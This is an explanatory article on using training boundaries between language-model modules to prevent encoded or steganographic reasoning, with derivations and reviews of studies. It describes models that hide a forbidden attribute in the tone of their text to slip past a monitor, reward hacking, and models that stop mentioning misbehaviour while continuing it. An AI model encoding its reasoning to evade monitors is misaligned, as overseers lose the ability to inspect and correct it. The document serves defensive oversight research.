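# Training boundaries between modules as a defense against encoded reasoning

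## How reward reaches the text passed between modules

A training boundary is any arrangement that keeps the training signal for one part of an AI system from changing another part. Such boundaries can be used in systems built from language models (neural networks that generate text a word or word fragment at a time) where one module writes a passage that people can read and another module acts on it. Researchers who favour these boundaries worry that training the whole system for good results will turn the passage into a private code, or into gibberish, that helps the system perform but that its overseers can't understand. The simplest boundary is to freeze one module, which means leaving its weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour, unchanged while the rest of the system trains. Another is to train the modules separately, on different signals.

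The writer is the module that produces the readable text, called the intermediate. The reader is the module that takes the intermediate and produces an answer or an action. An intermediate may be a summary, a label, a subquestion for another model, or a chain of thought, which is the reasoning a language model writes before its final answer. The writer and reader may be two models or one model at two moments. With a chain of thought, the same model writes the reasoning and then reads it.

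In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) built a small pipeline of this sort at Google DeepMind. A language model receives a synthetic loan application and rewrites it without the applicant's nationality. It then accepts or rejects the applicant based on the rewrite alone. A frozen monitor model reads the rewrite and penalizes any mention of nationality. The researchers rigged the data so that nationality always predicts the correct decision, while cash flow predicts it in only 70% of cases. A system that follows its instructions can therefore be right about 70% of the time, and a much higher score means that the rewrite is somehow still conveying nationality.

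Information about nationality still got through when reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) rewarded both steps for the final decision. The system scored above the level possible without nationality, while the monitor found almost nothing to penalize. In one pair of rewrites, the researchers changed an applicant from Welsh to English and kept every other fact the same. The Welsh applicant's summary described an income of $61,468 against expenses of $61,113 as "a very low debt-to-income ratio", while the English applicant's summary described the same figures as leaving "very little disposable income". A person checking either summary for nationality would have passed it.

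*Emergence of Steganography Between Large Language Models* describes a similar case in which two models screen job candidates, and the one that summarizes cover letters also has access to sensitive information.

### Why readable text is worth protecting

An overseer who can read the intermediate can inspect a step between the input and the action. In the loan pipeline, a bank would read it to check that nationality played no part. For more capable agents, the argument for a readable intermediate is that it helps catch misconduct early. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper with authors from several of the largest AI laboratories, pointed out that models which exploit a flaw in their reward or sabotage a task often write the intention down first, in phrases as blunt as "Let's hack".

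They also gave a structural reason to expect this. In a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, information can flow from later layers back to earlier ones only through the text the model has written. A long enough chain of serial reasoning therefore has to pass through that text, which serves as working memory. The argument doesn't imply that the text will be intelligible. Korbak and colleagues attribute its intelligibility to pretraining on human writing, which leaves models inclined to use words much as people do, and training for outcomes may weaken that inclination.

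In OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, monitors that saw the reasoning did far better than monitors that saw only actions and final outputs. Baker and colleagues (2025) found in *CoT Monitoring* that GPT-4o could effectively monitor the reasoning of o3-mini, a stronger model, for reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend.

The text passed between modules can be useful without being a complete account of the computation. Schulz (2025), in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, asks only that the model be unable to reason its way to a dangerous act without the monitor catching it. By that standard, irrelevant padding in the text is harmless, and so is computation that doesn't appear in the text, provided the model cannot do anything catastrophic with that computation alone.

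### Four ways the text can fail

Encoded reasoning is reasoning carried by text in a form that a human reader does not understand. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (Liu, Williams-King and colleagues, 2026) defines it as reasoning in which progress toward the answer depends on codebooks, positional rules or punctuation patterns that go beyond the normal meaning of the words. Because the answer depends on the encoded text, deleting or paraphrasing that text hurts performance. When the code sits inside text that appears to be about something else, the reasoning is steganographic, as it was in the loan rewrites. Leakage is whatever the reader extracts from an intermediate beyond its intended meaning.

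Language drift is the loss of ordinary grammar or meaning when developers optimize a language-trained model for task success. Researchers had reported the effect by 2020. Schulz treats drift as one form of encoded reasoning, alongside steganography and what he calls alien reasoning, which uses concepts foreign to people. Distinguishing drift is useful in practice because readers can see it, whereas steganographic text looks normal. Drifted text may or may not carry a code. Schulz cites evaluations of OpenAI's o3 in which the reasoning used unusual terms in non-standard ways, forming a dialect that can be hard to interpret.

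With omission, every sentence in the text may be plain and true, but the text leaves out a consideration that affected the answer. With bypass, the answer depends on the input through a path that doesn't include the text. The loan pipeline prevents the obvious bypass by withholding the original application from the reader. A chain of thought allows it, because the question is still in the model's context when it answers. Liu and colleagues distinguish two kinds of bypass. In post-hoc reasoning, the model's answer is fixed before it writes the justification or early in the writing. In internalized reasoning, the model computes silently while it produces text that may be filler. Omission and bypass often occur together, because a consideration left out of the text can affect the answer only through a bypass or a code in the text.

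Omission and bypass are current concerns in the newest systems. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, reported safety researchers' view that OpenAI's Astra model does less of its reasoning in visible text. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that stronger base models and some architectural changes improve reasoning without a chain of thought, and that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase a model's control over what its chain of thought contains. The study calls its measures of these two abilities imperfect proxies but still concludes that models will become harder to monitor as they scale. A training boundary targets encoded reasoning and language drift, but it does little to prevent a bypass unless the design also keeps the input away from the reader.

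### The gradient that reaches the writer

Let x be the input, z the intermediate and y the answer. The writer is a probability distribution over texts, W_φ(z|x), with weights φ. The reader is a distribution over answers, R_θ(y|x,z), with weights θ. The system samples z from the writer and then y from the reader, and it receives an outcome reward r(x,y), a score that depends on the answer or its consequences. Training tries to raise the average score:

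J(φ,θ) = E[r(x,y)], where z ~ W_φ(z|x) and y ~ R_θ(y|x,z)

Liu and colleagues use the same form to describe sampling a chain of thought and its answer, with one model in both roles. In the loan pipeline, the reader is R_θ(y|z) because it never receives x.

The reward does not mention z. The intermediate affects the score only through what the reader does with it, and for a given input and text the expected reward is

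Q_θ(x,z) = Σ_y R_θ(y|x,z) r(x,y)

so that J is the average over inputs of Σ_z W_φ(z|x) Q_θ(x,z). Only W_φ in that sum depends on the writer's weights. Differentiating it, and using the identity ∇W = W ∇log W, gives

∇_φ J = E[Q_θ(x,z) ∇_φ log W_φ(z|x)] = E[r(x,y) ∇_φ log W_φ(z|x)]

This is the writer's policy gradient. In practice, the training program samples a text and an answer, scores the answer, and shifts φ to make that text more probable in proportion to the score. The credit goes to the whole text, including its incidental choices of synonym, order and tone. Korbak and colleagues make the same point when they compare chains of thought to a network's internal activations, which training optimizes through their contribution to a rewarded answer without supervising them directly.

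The reader has a gradient of its own, E[r(x,y) ∇_θ log R_θ(y|x,z)], and the two expressions show what each boundary does.

Freezing the reader removes the update to θ and leaves the writer's expression exactly as it was. Q_θ is now a fixed landscape, and the writer climbs it. Suppose the writer chooses among a finite menu of phrasings, with one adjustable preference score (a logit) for each phrasing and input. The gradient on the logit for phrasing z is then, for that input,

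W_φ(z|x) [Q_θ(x,z) − V(x)]

where V(x) is the average of Q_θ over the phrasings the writer currently uses. The pressure disappears only when all the phrasings in use earn the same expected reward. A frozen reader thus protects the wording to the extent that it reacts identically to phrasings which a person would regard as equivalent, and the loan example suggests how much a change of tone can matter. Such a reader cannot learn a new code. The writer can still learn the reader's existing habits.

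Freezing the writer keeps its parameters φ fixed regardless of the reward, so the distribution of texts it produces for each input does not change. The reader still receives a gradient, so it can learn to exploit any regularity already in the text.

If writer and reader share one set of weights ω, as in an ordinary reasoning model, the two gradients add up in the same place:

∇_ω J = E[r(x,y) (∇_ω log W_ω(z|x) + ∇_ω log R_ω(y|x,z))]

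A developer can delete the first term, but the second still changes ω, and therefore the writer. This is one way to get the feedback spillover that *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* (2025) examines.

Engineers often separate modules with a stop-gradient, an instruction that prevents the error signal from flowing backward across a connection. The derivation shows that when the intermediate is sampled text, the policy gradient uses only the number r and never differentiates through the reader. A stop-gradient between reader and writer therefore has no effect if the training program still multiplies the writer's log-probabilities by the outcome reward.

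### Routes that do not depend on the reader

Developers sometimes reward the text itself. If m(z) is a score for the intermediate text z and λ is its weight, the objective becomes J + λE[m(z)], and the writer's gradient gains the term λE[m(z) ∇_φ log W_φ(z|x)]. The reader's weights do not appear in that term, so freezing the reader does not remove it. The score might come from a monitor that looks for bad intentions, a penalty on length, or a rule about style. For example, Schulz notes that DeepSeek trained its models to keep to a consistent language in their reasoning.

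Such scores have side effects. Skaf and colleagues (2025, *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*) penalized particular strings that a model needed in its reasoning, and the model substituted other strings. Baker and colleagues added a monitor of the reasoning to the reward and got more capable and better-behaved agents when optimization was light. With further training, according to Schulz's summary, models can stop mentioning the misbehaviour but continue it. Schulz expects that penalizing certain topics would encourage new vocabulary for them, while penalizing anything suspicious or unintelligible would favour steganography.

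Encoding does not require direct reward, however. In one of their loan experiments, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's penalty, which rewarded the model for mentioning nationality. The model still left nationality out of the rewrite and encoded it, so the outcome reward was enough to produce the code, at least in that setting. The researchers suspect that the model was already disinclined to mention nationality before training, and that this shaped what it explored.

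A developer may also open this route by mistake, because a boundary specified in the design document can realistically fail in the data pipeline. According to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, OpenAI discovered that some of its grader models had been able to see the chains of thought of the models in training. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected graders scored 1.5% of trajectories. Anthropic made the same kind of error in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, and Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* counted that as at least the second independent incident at the company. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability. The reviewer mostly agreed, but cautioned that frontier training runs are so large that a tiny fraction of one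 may contain more reinforcement learning than almost any published experiment on how fast monitorability decays.

Reward can also reach the text through selection, without an explicit reward gradient. *Steganography in Chain of Thought Reasoning* (A Ray, 2022) describes a loop in which a model samples many chains of thought, an external measure scores them, and the developer adds the successful ones to the training set. The training step is ordinary imitation, but imitating only the successes means following E[s ∇_φ log W_φ(z|x)], where s is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. While the model being trained is still the one that produced the samples, this is the policy gradient with s in place of r. Ray concluded that putting sampled text back into the training data is enough to produce the effect, without an elaborate reinforcement learning algorithm.

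Choosing among finished models has the same effect on a coarser scale. A team that trains several writers and keeps the one whose pipeline scores best has applied outcome reward to φ, even if it never updated any of the writers on outcomes. Korbak and colleagues worry that selection also happens across training runs, because if developers use a monitor to find and patch the flaws that models exploit, the exploits that survive will tend to be those the monitor misses. They also suggest using selection to preserve monitorability, by going back to an earlier checkpoint (a saved copy of the model from partway through training) when it declines. The Redwood reviewer notes that OpenAI sometimes trains new models on the outputs of older ones, which may pass on whatever had gone wrong in the older models' reasoning. A writer trained this way could have those problems even if it is frozen afterward.

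### Two phrasings: an illustration

This invented example is small enough to work out by hand. Each case has a hidden attribute, "accept" or "reject", with equal odds, and the correct decision matches it. The writer receives the attribute but is not supposed to convey it. It can describe the case in phrasing A or phrasing B, which mean the same thing to a person. The reader receives only the phrasing. Before training, it accepts with probability 0.6 after A and 0.5 after B, the kind of slight quirk any language model might have.

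A writer that ignores the attribute scores 0.50, whichever phrasing it prefers. A writer that uses A for "accept" and B for "reject" scores 0.55, because it is right in 60% of the "accept" cases and 50% of the "reject" cases. While the reader stays frozen, that gain of 0.05 is the only incentive to encode. If training can also change the reader, the reader learns to accept after every A and reject after every B, and the score rises to 1.00.

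A single formula covers all the cases. Let p be the probability that the writer uses the matching phrasing, and let a and b be the reader's probabilities of accepting after A and after B. Then

score = 0.5 + 0.5 (2p − 1)(a − b)

The factor (2p − 1) measures how much the writer encodes, and (a − b) measures how much the reader decodes. Because the score depends on their product, training pushes each module to learn the code in proportion to how much the other already uses it. If both factors are exactly zero, training pushes neither module toward the code. If a small quirk in one module makes its factor nonzero, joint training starts to increase the other factor, and the two then reinforce each other.

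| Writer | Reader frozen at 0.6 and 0.5 | Reader trained on this writer |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the attribute (p = 0.5) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Matches 60% of the time (p = 0.6) | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Always matches (p = 1) | 0.55 | 1.00 |

The top row shows why freezing the writer can help. If the writer's phrasing doesn't depend on the attribute, the text carries no information about it, and no reader can do better than 0.50, however long it trains. The middle row shows the limit of that protection. If the writer already uses the matching phrasing 60% of the time, perhaps through an accident of its earlier training, freezing preserves that leak and a trained reader can reach 0.60. A developer who chose among several frozen writers by their final scores would tend to pick one with such a leak.

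Selecting training data by outcome has the same effect. Suppose the developer keeps the reader frozen and, in each round, discards every failed case and retrains the writer to imitate its own successes exactly. In "accept" cases, phrasing A succeeds 60% of the time and phrasing B 50%, so each round multiplies the odds of A over B by 1.2. In "reject" cases, B succeeds 50% of the time and A 40%, so each round multiplies the odds of B over A by 1.25. After ten rounds, a writer that started at even odds uses A in 86% of "accept" cases and B in 90% of "reject" cases.

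Developers commonly add a penalty for moving away from the original model, measured by KL divergence, which is how far one probability distribution has shifted from another. Ray's post suggested that this penalty does not apply to the choice between equivalent wordings, so hidden information would settle there. A commenter objected that the penalty does apply, because a model that was indifferent between two phrasings and now always uses one of them has changed its distribution. Ray accepted the correction and made a weaker claim, that hiding information incurs the smallest penalty wherever the original model was undecided. The commenter thought changes of content would incur a smaller penalty than odd changes of grammar.

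In the two-phrasing case, suppose the penalty has weight β and the original writer is equally likely to use A or B. The best writer then uses the matching phrasing with odds of exp(Δ/β) to 1, where Δ is the difference in expected reward between the two phrasings. With the frozen reader, Δ is 0.1, so at a β of 0.1 the writer matches 73% of the time and scores about 0.52. With a fully trained reader, Δ is 1.0, and at the same β the writer matches more than 99.99% of the time. The commenter was right that encoding always incurs some penalty, but whether the penalty deters encoding depends on how much the reader's use of the code raises the reward. This is a reason to freeze the reader even though the writer still receives a gradient.

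### The suggestion of separate training

Alignment researchers suggested early on, in online discussion, that separate training might obstruct a shared code. In *Note Taking Without Hidden Messages*, Hoagy (2022) considered two networks that must each put their internal state into written notes. Both have learned human language from similar material, so the ordinary meaning of their notes should largely agree. Hidden information has no Schelling point (an obvious choice that parties would converge on without communicating), so each network should encode it in its own way. In the two-phrasing formula, a writer may have a strong private code while a reader trained separately has an (a − b) near zero for that code.

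Hoagy saw that the advantage would not last if the two networks then trained together. Joint training would at first favour plain language, because each network could interpret the other's English but not its code. As training approached equilibrium, the networks would develop a new shared code, so the trick could work only once. Hoagy therefore proposed keeping them apart and penalizing any note that would be improbable coming from the other network or from an earlier checkpoint of the same one. He still feared that the mechanisms for hiding information would persist and that the code would return quickly once the penalty stopped.

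In a comment on Ray's post, Hoagy put the idea more simply, suggesting several separately trained models that have to respond to each other's thoughts. Ray called this one of several possible "barriers" past which optimization for hidden information becomes difficult, and thought stop-gradients might have a similar but weaker effect. Ray also thought it was premature to work on remedies before someone had demonstrated the phenomenon, and Hoagy had not yet properly tested the proposal. Schulz later added freezing to the argument, reasoning that jointly trained models can learn the same encoding, but a frozen model cannot learn a new one, which pushes its partners back toward language it already understands.

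This argument assumes that codes are arbitrary. Hoagy acknowledged in a footnote that there may be "natural" ways to hide information, which separately trained models would converge on. Writing a gloomy summary for an applicant the system should refuse seems to be one of them, since any model that has learned English can already interpret its tone.

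## What happens when writer and reader are trained together

Without a training boundary, the outcome reward reaches both modules, and each can adapt to the other. Researchers first studied this arrangement in emergent communication, a field in which neural networks start with no language and invent one to solve a shared task. In the field's standard test, the referential game, the writer sees a target object and sends a message made of symbols with no preset meaning. The reader sees the message and several candidate objects, and picks one. If the reader picks the target, both networks receive the same reward, and training makes the message and interpretation that led to the pick more likely. Over many rounds, the symbols take on whatever meanings lead to correct picks.

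In *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017) built a two-way version of the game. Its world has 64 objects, one for each combination of four colours, four shapes and four line styles. One network, the answerer, sees an object. The other, the questioner, can't see the object but is assigned two of its attributes to report, such as colour and shape. Each network sends the other one symbol per round for two rounds, and then the questioner guesses the two attributes. The researchers trained the pair on 80% of the objects and tested it on the rest.

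The networks solved the game perfectly on the training objects in every version. With 64 symbols each, they developed a code unlike language, in which the answerer mostly ignored the questions and gave every object its own pairs of symbols. Both 14–31 and 40–1, for example, stood for the filled red triangle. The code had no pairs for objects outside the training set, and accuracy on new objects was 25.6%. The researchers then cut the vocabularies to three symbols for the questioner and twelve for the answerer, enough for one symbol per attribute and one per value. The networks still developed a code in which the answerer's second symbol meant nothing without the first, and accuracy on new objects rose only to 38.5%. Symbols acquired stable meanings only when the researchers gave the answerer just four symbols and erased its memory between rounds, which raised accuracy on new objects to 74.4%.

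These networks were tiny and were not trained on any human language, so the result is weak evidence about language models. But it does show that task reward alone does not favor one working code over another. The structure that would help a person learn the code appeared only after the researchers made the alternatives impractical.

### Agents that begin with English

Modules built from language models start with a language that people share, but they may not keep it when they are trained together. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019) measures this change directly in a translation game. A writer translates French into English, and a reader translates that English into German. Both first learn from human translations of TED talks. The researchers then train them together on image captions, giving them only the French and German versions. The reader learns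 to predict the correct German from the writer's message. The writer's reward is the log-probability that the reader assigns to that German, with no separate reward for the quality of the English.

The same images have human English captions, so the researchers could score both the writer's and the reader's output with BLEU, which measures how closely a translation's word sequences match those of a human translation. A fall in the English score means drift. Lu, Singhal and colleagues later ran the same game with a different way of estimating the writer's gradient (*Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, 2020). The table gives both sets of results.

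| Training | Lee and colleagues: English | Lee and colleagues: German | Lu and colleagues: English | Lu and colleagues: German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 27.18 | 16.30 | 29.39 | 15.68 |
| Writer frozen, reader trained | 27.18 | 22.37 | 29.39 | 22.02 |
| Joint, task reward only | – | – | 14.50 | 27.11 |
| Joint, task reward only, message length capped | 12.38 | 24.51 | 23.41 | 26.94 |
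| Joint, with scores for fluency and match to the image | 24.75 | 28.08 | – | – |
| Joint, with replay of human translations | – | – | 29.73 | 27.35 |
| Seeded iterated learning | – | – | 29.40 | 28.29 |

Joint training on the task reward improved the German translations but made the English messages much worse. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, the message describing an old man in a black jacket began "a old teaching black watching" and ended by repeating the word "table", yet the German correctly described an older man. Some words also changed meaning. One pair of models used "punk" in 15 of the 35 development captions where the human English had "child". Nothing in the training data linked the two words, so the new meaning must have arisen during joint training.

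Lee and colleagues also rewarded the writer for messages that were probable under an ordinary English language model. With the largest such model, the English score recovered from 12.38 to 23.60, but the messages could be fluent and wrong, and they had too many quotation marks, which are common in general English text and rare in captions. Adding a reward for how well the message matched the image raised the English score to 24.75 and removed the swapped meanings, at least in the examples the researchers examined.

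The German score also rose under these constraints, from 24.51 to 28.08. If drift had been an efficient code that the task required, forcing the writer back toward English should have lowered the score. At least part of the drift in this game seems to have been a failure of optimization, because the reward signal was noisy and English was a better code than the one training produced.

### Fluent and true, and still private

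In *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020) returned to the referential game with agents that start from English. The writer describes one of two cartoon scenes, and the reader has to identify it. The researchers tested each writer with its training partner and with human readers. On the harder image pairs, a writer that had learned from reward alone, with no English, scored 98% with its own reader and 50%, which is chance, with people.

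The study distinguishes three kinds of drift. Structural drift is the loss of fluency and grammar. Semantic drift is a change in the literal meaning of words used to describe the image, as when one model wrote "tree" for the ground. In pragmatic drift, a person and the trained reader draw different conclusions from the same message, even if the message is fluent and accurate.

To isolate pragmatic drift, the researchers let the writer choose only among captions that people had written for the target image, so every message was fluent and true. They then let joint training change more and more of the two agents.

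| What joint training could change | Trained reader | Human reader |
|---|---|---|
| The writer's caption chooser | 88% | 92% |
| The chooser and the writer's image network | 92% | 90% |
| The chooser and both agents' image networks | 96% | 88% |

As the agents became freer to adapt to each other, the trained reader got better at picking the right picture and people got slightly worse, by four points. In one test case the writer sent "Mike has a hat", which was true of both pictures. A person had to guess, but the trained reader picked correctly. The researchers suggest that the pair had come to use the sentence for something narrower, such as a yellow hat or even the brightness of the pixels. The trained reader's gain came from information that no person could find in the caption. This is the same kind of leak as in the loan summaries, even though people wrote every sentence the writer sent.

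### Seeded iterated learning and its replication

Lu and colleagues based their remedy, seeded iterated learning, on a theory of how human languages keep their structure as children learn them from adults. It starts with a pretrained writer and reader, called the students. In each cycle, the training program copies the students to make a pair of teachers and trains the teachers together on the task, for 4,000 steps in the translation game. The teacher writer then produces messages, and the student writer trains for 200 steps to imitate them. Next, the student reader trains for 300 steps to adjust to the new student writer, whose weights stay fixed. The next cycle's teachers are copies of these updated students.

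The imitation phase is short, and a student learns regular patterns before oddities, so it picks up most of the teachers' improvement and leaves out much of their private usage. In line with this explanation, Lu and colleagues found that a separate language model assigned higher probability to the student's English than to its teacher's after most cycles. The final scores, 29.40 for English and 28.29 for German, were the best combination in their experiments. The writer still produced poor prose in places, such as "a man doing the datadon a black barbecue" for a man cooking burgers on a black grill.

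The researchers also stopped the cycles after 20,000, 40,000 or 60,000 steps and continued with ordinary joint training. Each time, the English score immediately began to fall sharply, while the German score kept rising. The earlier cycles had not made the models resistant to drift.

The main rival method replays human translations during joint training. In a follow-up, *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) found that with replay, the English score held up for about 150,000 steps and then suddenly collapsed. At about the same point, the gradients from the task and the human data began to point in opposite directions. Giving the human data more weight delayed the collapse but lowered the task score. Seeded iterated learning avoided the collapse but left the writer worse at predicting real human sentences. Adding replay to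 the teachers' training improved on both methods in most respects.

In a 2022 workshop paper, *Countering Language Drift with KL Regularization*, Noukhovitch, Lavoie and colleagues reran the translation game with models that started from better scores. They reported that under plain joint training, the models drifted much less than in the earlier papers and still did fairly well on the task. Seeded iterated learning didn't help. Their runs lasted 40,000 steps, though, so they could not have seen a collapse that takes 150,000.

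The researchers also measured whether the reader still understands normal English, which earlier papers had ignored. After joint training, the readers translated human-written English into German about as well as before or better, even when their writers had drifted. The researchers consider this good news for anyone who wants to deploy the reader, for example in a booking system that takes requests from people. But it also complicates oversight, because a reader can understand both English and a private code, so testing it on ordinary English would not reveal the code.

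### What a KL penalty constrains

With a KL penalty on the writer, and W_0 standing for the writer before joint training, the objective from the previous section becomes

J(φ,θ) − β E_x[KL(W_φ(·|x) ‖ W_0(·|x))]

The KL term is the average, over texts z that the current writer produces, of log W_φ(z|x) − log W_0(z|x).

The penalty works well against visible damage. When Lazaridou and colleagues trained an English captioning model on task reward without it, the model produced strings like "it is camping camping", and an independent language model gave its messages an average log-probability of −442. With the penalty, the average was −11.75, close to the original captioner's −8.63. But people who read the penalized messages chose the right image only 69% of the time, compared with 78% for messages from the original captioner, which had never trained on the game.

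The penalty also limits how much hidden information the text can carry. Suppose the original writer's text doesn't depend on some attribute h, such as nationality, once the rest of the input is fixed. The average KL then splits into two parts that can't be negative: the information that the new text carries about h, and the overall shift in the writer's style. So the hidden information can't exceed the average KL. But this limit applies to the whole text, so even a small shift per token can leave room to encode a decision. If the distribution of a 200-token summary moves by only 0.01 nats per token, the total KL is 2 nats, or nearly 3 bits, which is more than the one bit needed to accept or reject a loan.

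The penalty leaves the reader free. In the two-phrasing example, let u = 2p − 1 measure how much the writer encodes and v = a − b how much the reader decodes. For small u the penalty is about βu²/2, so the objective is

0.5 + 0.5uv − βu²/2

No value of β makes plain writing with no decoding (u = v = 0) a maximum of this expression. If the reader decodes by a small amount v, the writer's best response is u = v/(2β), which raises the objective by v²/(8β). A larger β makes the code weaker but doesn't remove the incentive to have one. A matching penalty on the reader, γv²/2, removes that incentive near u = v = 0 if βγ > 1/4. This penalty would also discourage the reader from learning anything useful, which may be why designers usually penalize only the writer.

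Much depends on the choice of reference model. Lu and colleagues tested a KL penalty in the translation game, and it did worse on both English and German than joint training without a penalty. They noted that minimizing KL(W_φ ‖ Q) for a reference model Q rewards both text that is likely under Q and randomness, and they blamed the randomness. Removing the reward for randomness gave better results than joint training without a penalty, but still more drift than seeded iterated learning. Their reference model had also been trained on English captions and never saw the French sentence, so the penalty could encourage plausible English but not a correct translation.

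Noukhovitch and colleagues instead used a slowly moving average of the writer's own weights as the reference. This reference does take the French text as input, and it gave them the best combined scores. However, the reference drifts along with a writer that changes slowly enough, so it mainly penalizes sudden changes.

### Natural language autoencoders

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, Anthropic, May 2026) suggests that joint training does not reliably produce private codes, because the system it describes was trained this way and its text was still readable. The system is meant to translate a language model's internal state into English. An activation is the list of numbers that a model computes at one layer for one position in a text. The writer, called the activation verbalizer, receives an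 activation and describes it in a few short paragraphs. The reader, called the activation reconstructor, receives only those paragraphs and tries to recover the original numbers. Both begin as copies of the model under study, but the reader keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from.

For an activation h, a description z and a reconstruction AR_θ(z), training minimizes the average squared error:

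L(φ,θ) = E[‖h − AR_θ(z)‖²], where z ~ AV_φ(z|h)

The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained, 1 − L/E[‖h − h̄‖²], where h̄ is the average activation. A reconstruction that always guesses h̄ scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1.

In the notation of the previous section, h is the input and the negative squared error is the reward. The reader gets information about h only through the text, z. On every batch, the reader takes a regression step toward the true activation, and the writer takes a reinforcement learning step toward descriptions from which the reader can reconstruct h well. No gradient flows from the reader back into the writer, but the writer's reward depends on the reader's reconstruction. The paper acknowledges that nothing in this objective requires z to be readable, or even to be about h.

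The researchers added two restraints, a KL penalty on the writer and a supervised warm start. For the warm start, Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and wrote short summaries of what a language model might be attending to at the point where each snippet ended. The writer learned to produce these summaries from the matching activations, and the reader learned to predict the activations from the summaries. After this stage alone, the reader's predictions explained about 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance. Joint training raised the figure to between 0.6 and 0.8, with gains roughly proportional to the logarithm of the number of steps.

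In early experiments without the warm start, some runs degenerated into garbled text even as the reconstruction improved. The same thing happened in the 2019 translation game, with much smaller models. With the warm start, the descriptions stayed in English throughout training and kept the layout of Claude's summaries, with short paragraphs under bold headings.

The descriptions were also useful to people. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the descriptions suggested that the model had become fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language. In other tests on Claude models, readers could recover user traits, such as gender or occupation, from the descriptions, and scores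 on such tests rose over training. Some of the gains were small. On one classification test, the Opus 4.6 descriptions improved from 83% to 86%.

Other groups have since found that verbalizers also produce informative descriptions for models they weren't trained on. *Taboo* models hint at a secret word but never say it. When *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied existing verbalizers to twelve such models, the descriptions named the word at 14% to 27% of positions. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, fed the verbalizer the difference between a model's activations before and after it learned to keep the secret, and recovered the word for most of the models they tried. A verbalizer might guess the word from hints in the surrounding text, so these results don't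 prove that it is reading the activation, but they do show that the descriptions give the answer in ordinary English.

### Whether the descriptions carry a code

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for hidden encoding by rewriting the writer's descriptions before giving them to the reader. If the writer had hidden information in its wording or layout, rewriting should destroy it and make the reconstruction much worse. Shuffling the paragraphs, paraphrasing them and translating them into French each reduced variance explained only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. Removing contradictions to make the text coherent and compressing it to two or three sentences each caused a substantial drop, which may have grown late in training. The researchers don't interpret this as steganography, because both of these rewrites delete content.

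An editing experiment independently supports this. Partway through a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 appears to plan the rhyme "rabbit". The researchers changed the description to mention a mouse, cheese and a house, ran both versions through the reader, and pushed the model's activation along the difference between the two outputs. About half the time, the model's new line rhymed with the mouse version. If the reader relied on a private code, we would not expect it to respond sensibly to words a person had substituted.

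These checks are good evidence against a code in the phrasing, but they are weaker evidence about the content. Many of the descriptions' claims about the input text are false, which is a serious problem. Given a passage on Korean historical records, for example, the writer named a particular chronicle that the passage never mentions. The rate of false claims stayed about the same over training, and the quality of the writing steadily declined. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than specific ones, and so were claims that recurred at several neighbouring positions.

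Some of the false claims carry information the reader uses. Deleting true claims hurt the reconstruction most, but deleting a false claim related to the passage hurt it more than deleting an unrelated one. The reader can apparently learn something true about the activation from the name of a chronicle of the right dynasty, even when the passage never mentions that chronicle. This is a form of leakage that the rewriting tests would miss, because a paraphrase or a French translation would preserve the false claim and whatever it conveys.

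Researchers outside Anthropic tested how much the truth of the descriptions depends on the warm start. They used Anthropic's released code on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and trained one autoencoder in the normal way. They gave another a warm start on summaries that Claude had been asked to make related to the text but false. After joint training, the normal version explained 0.70 of the variance and the one with the false start explained 0.68. Claude Opus 4.8 judged 7.6% of the individual claims in the normal version plausible, down from 21% before joint training. In the other version it judged 0.7% plausible, up from 0.08%.

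Whether the text was true thus made almost no difference to the reconstruction objective. Joint training did remove material that wasted space. When the same researchers ended every warm-start summary with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage, the sentence disappeared within 100 updates. They suspect that much of the useful information is in the last paragraph, which usually quotes the final word of the input correctly even when everything else is invented. The problem may look worse than it is because the model was small. The verbalizer for Opus 4.6 did much better, with about 64% of its claims about theme holding up, but only 28% of those about named entities and 24% of those about details.

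### What the starting point holds back

Joint training can teach a pair of models to communicate things that neither could convey before. In the autoencoder, it roughly doubled the variance explained, and no one could have supplied correct descriptions of the activations for the writer to copy. A boundary that blocked all adaptation would have prevented both this improvement and any private code.

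The warm start seems to have kept the text readable by making English the easiest code to improve. In the two-phrasing formula, each module learns a code in proportion to how much the other already uses it. After a warm start, both modules already use the ordinary meanings of words, so training strengthens those first, while a private code has to develop from small accidental quirks. In the translation game, both models also began with English, but they had learned it from TED talks on separate tasks, and they worked together poorly on captions at first, which left more to gain from new conventions.

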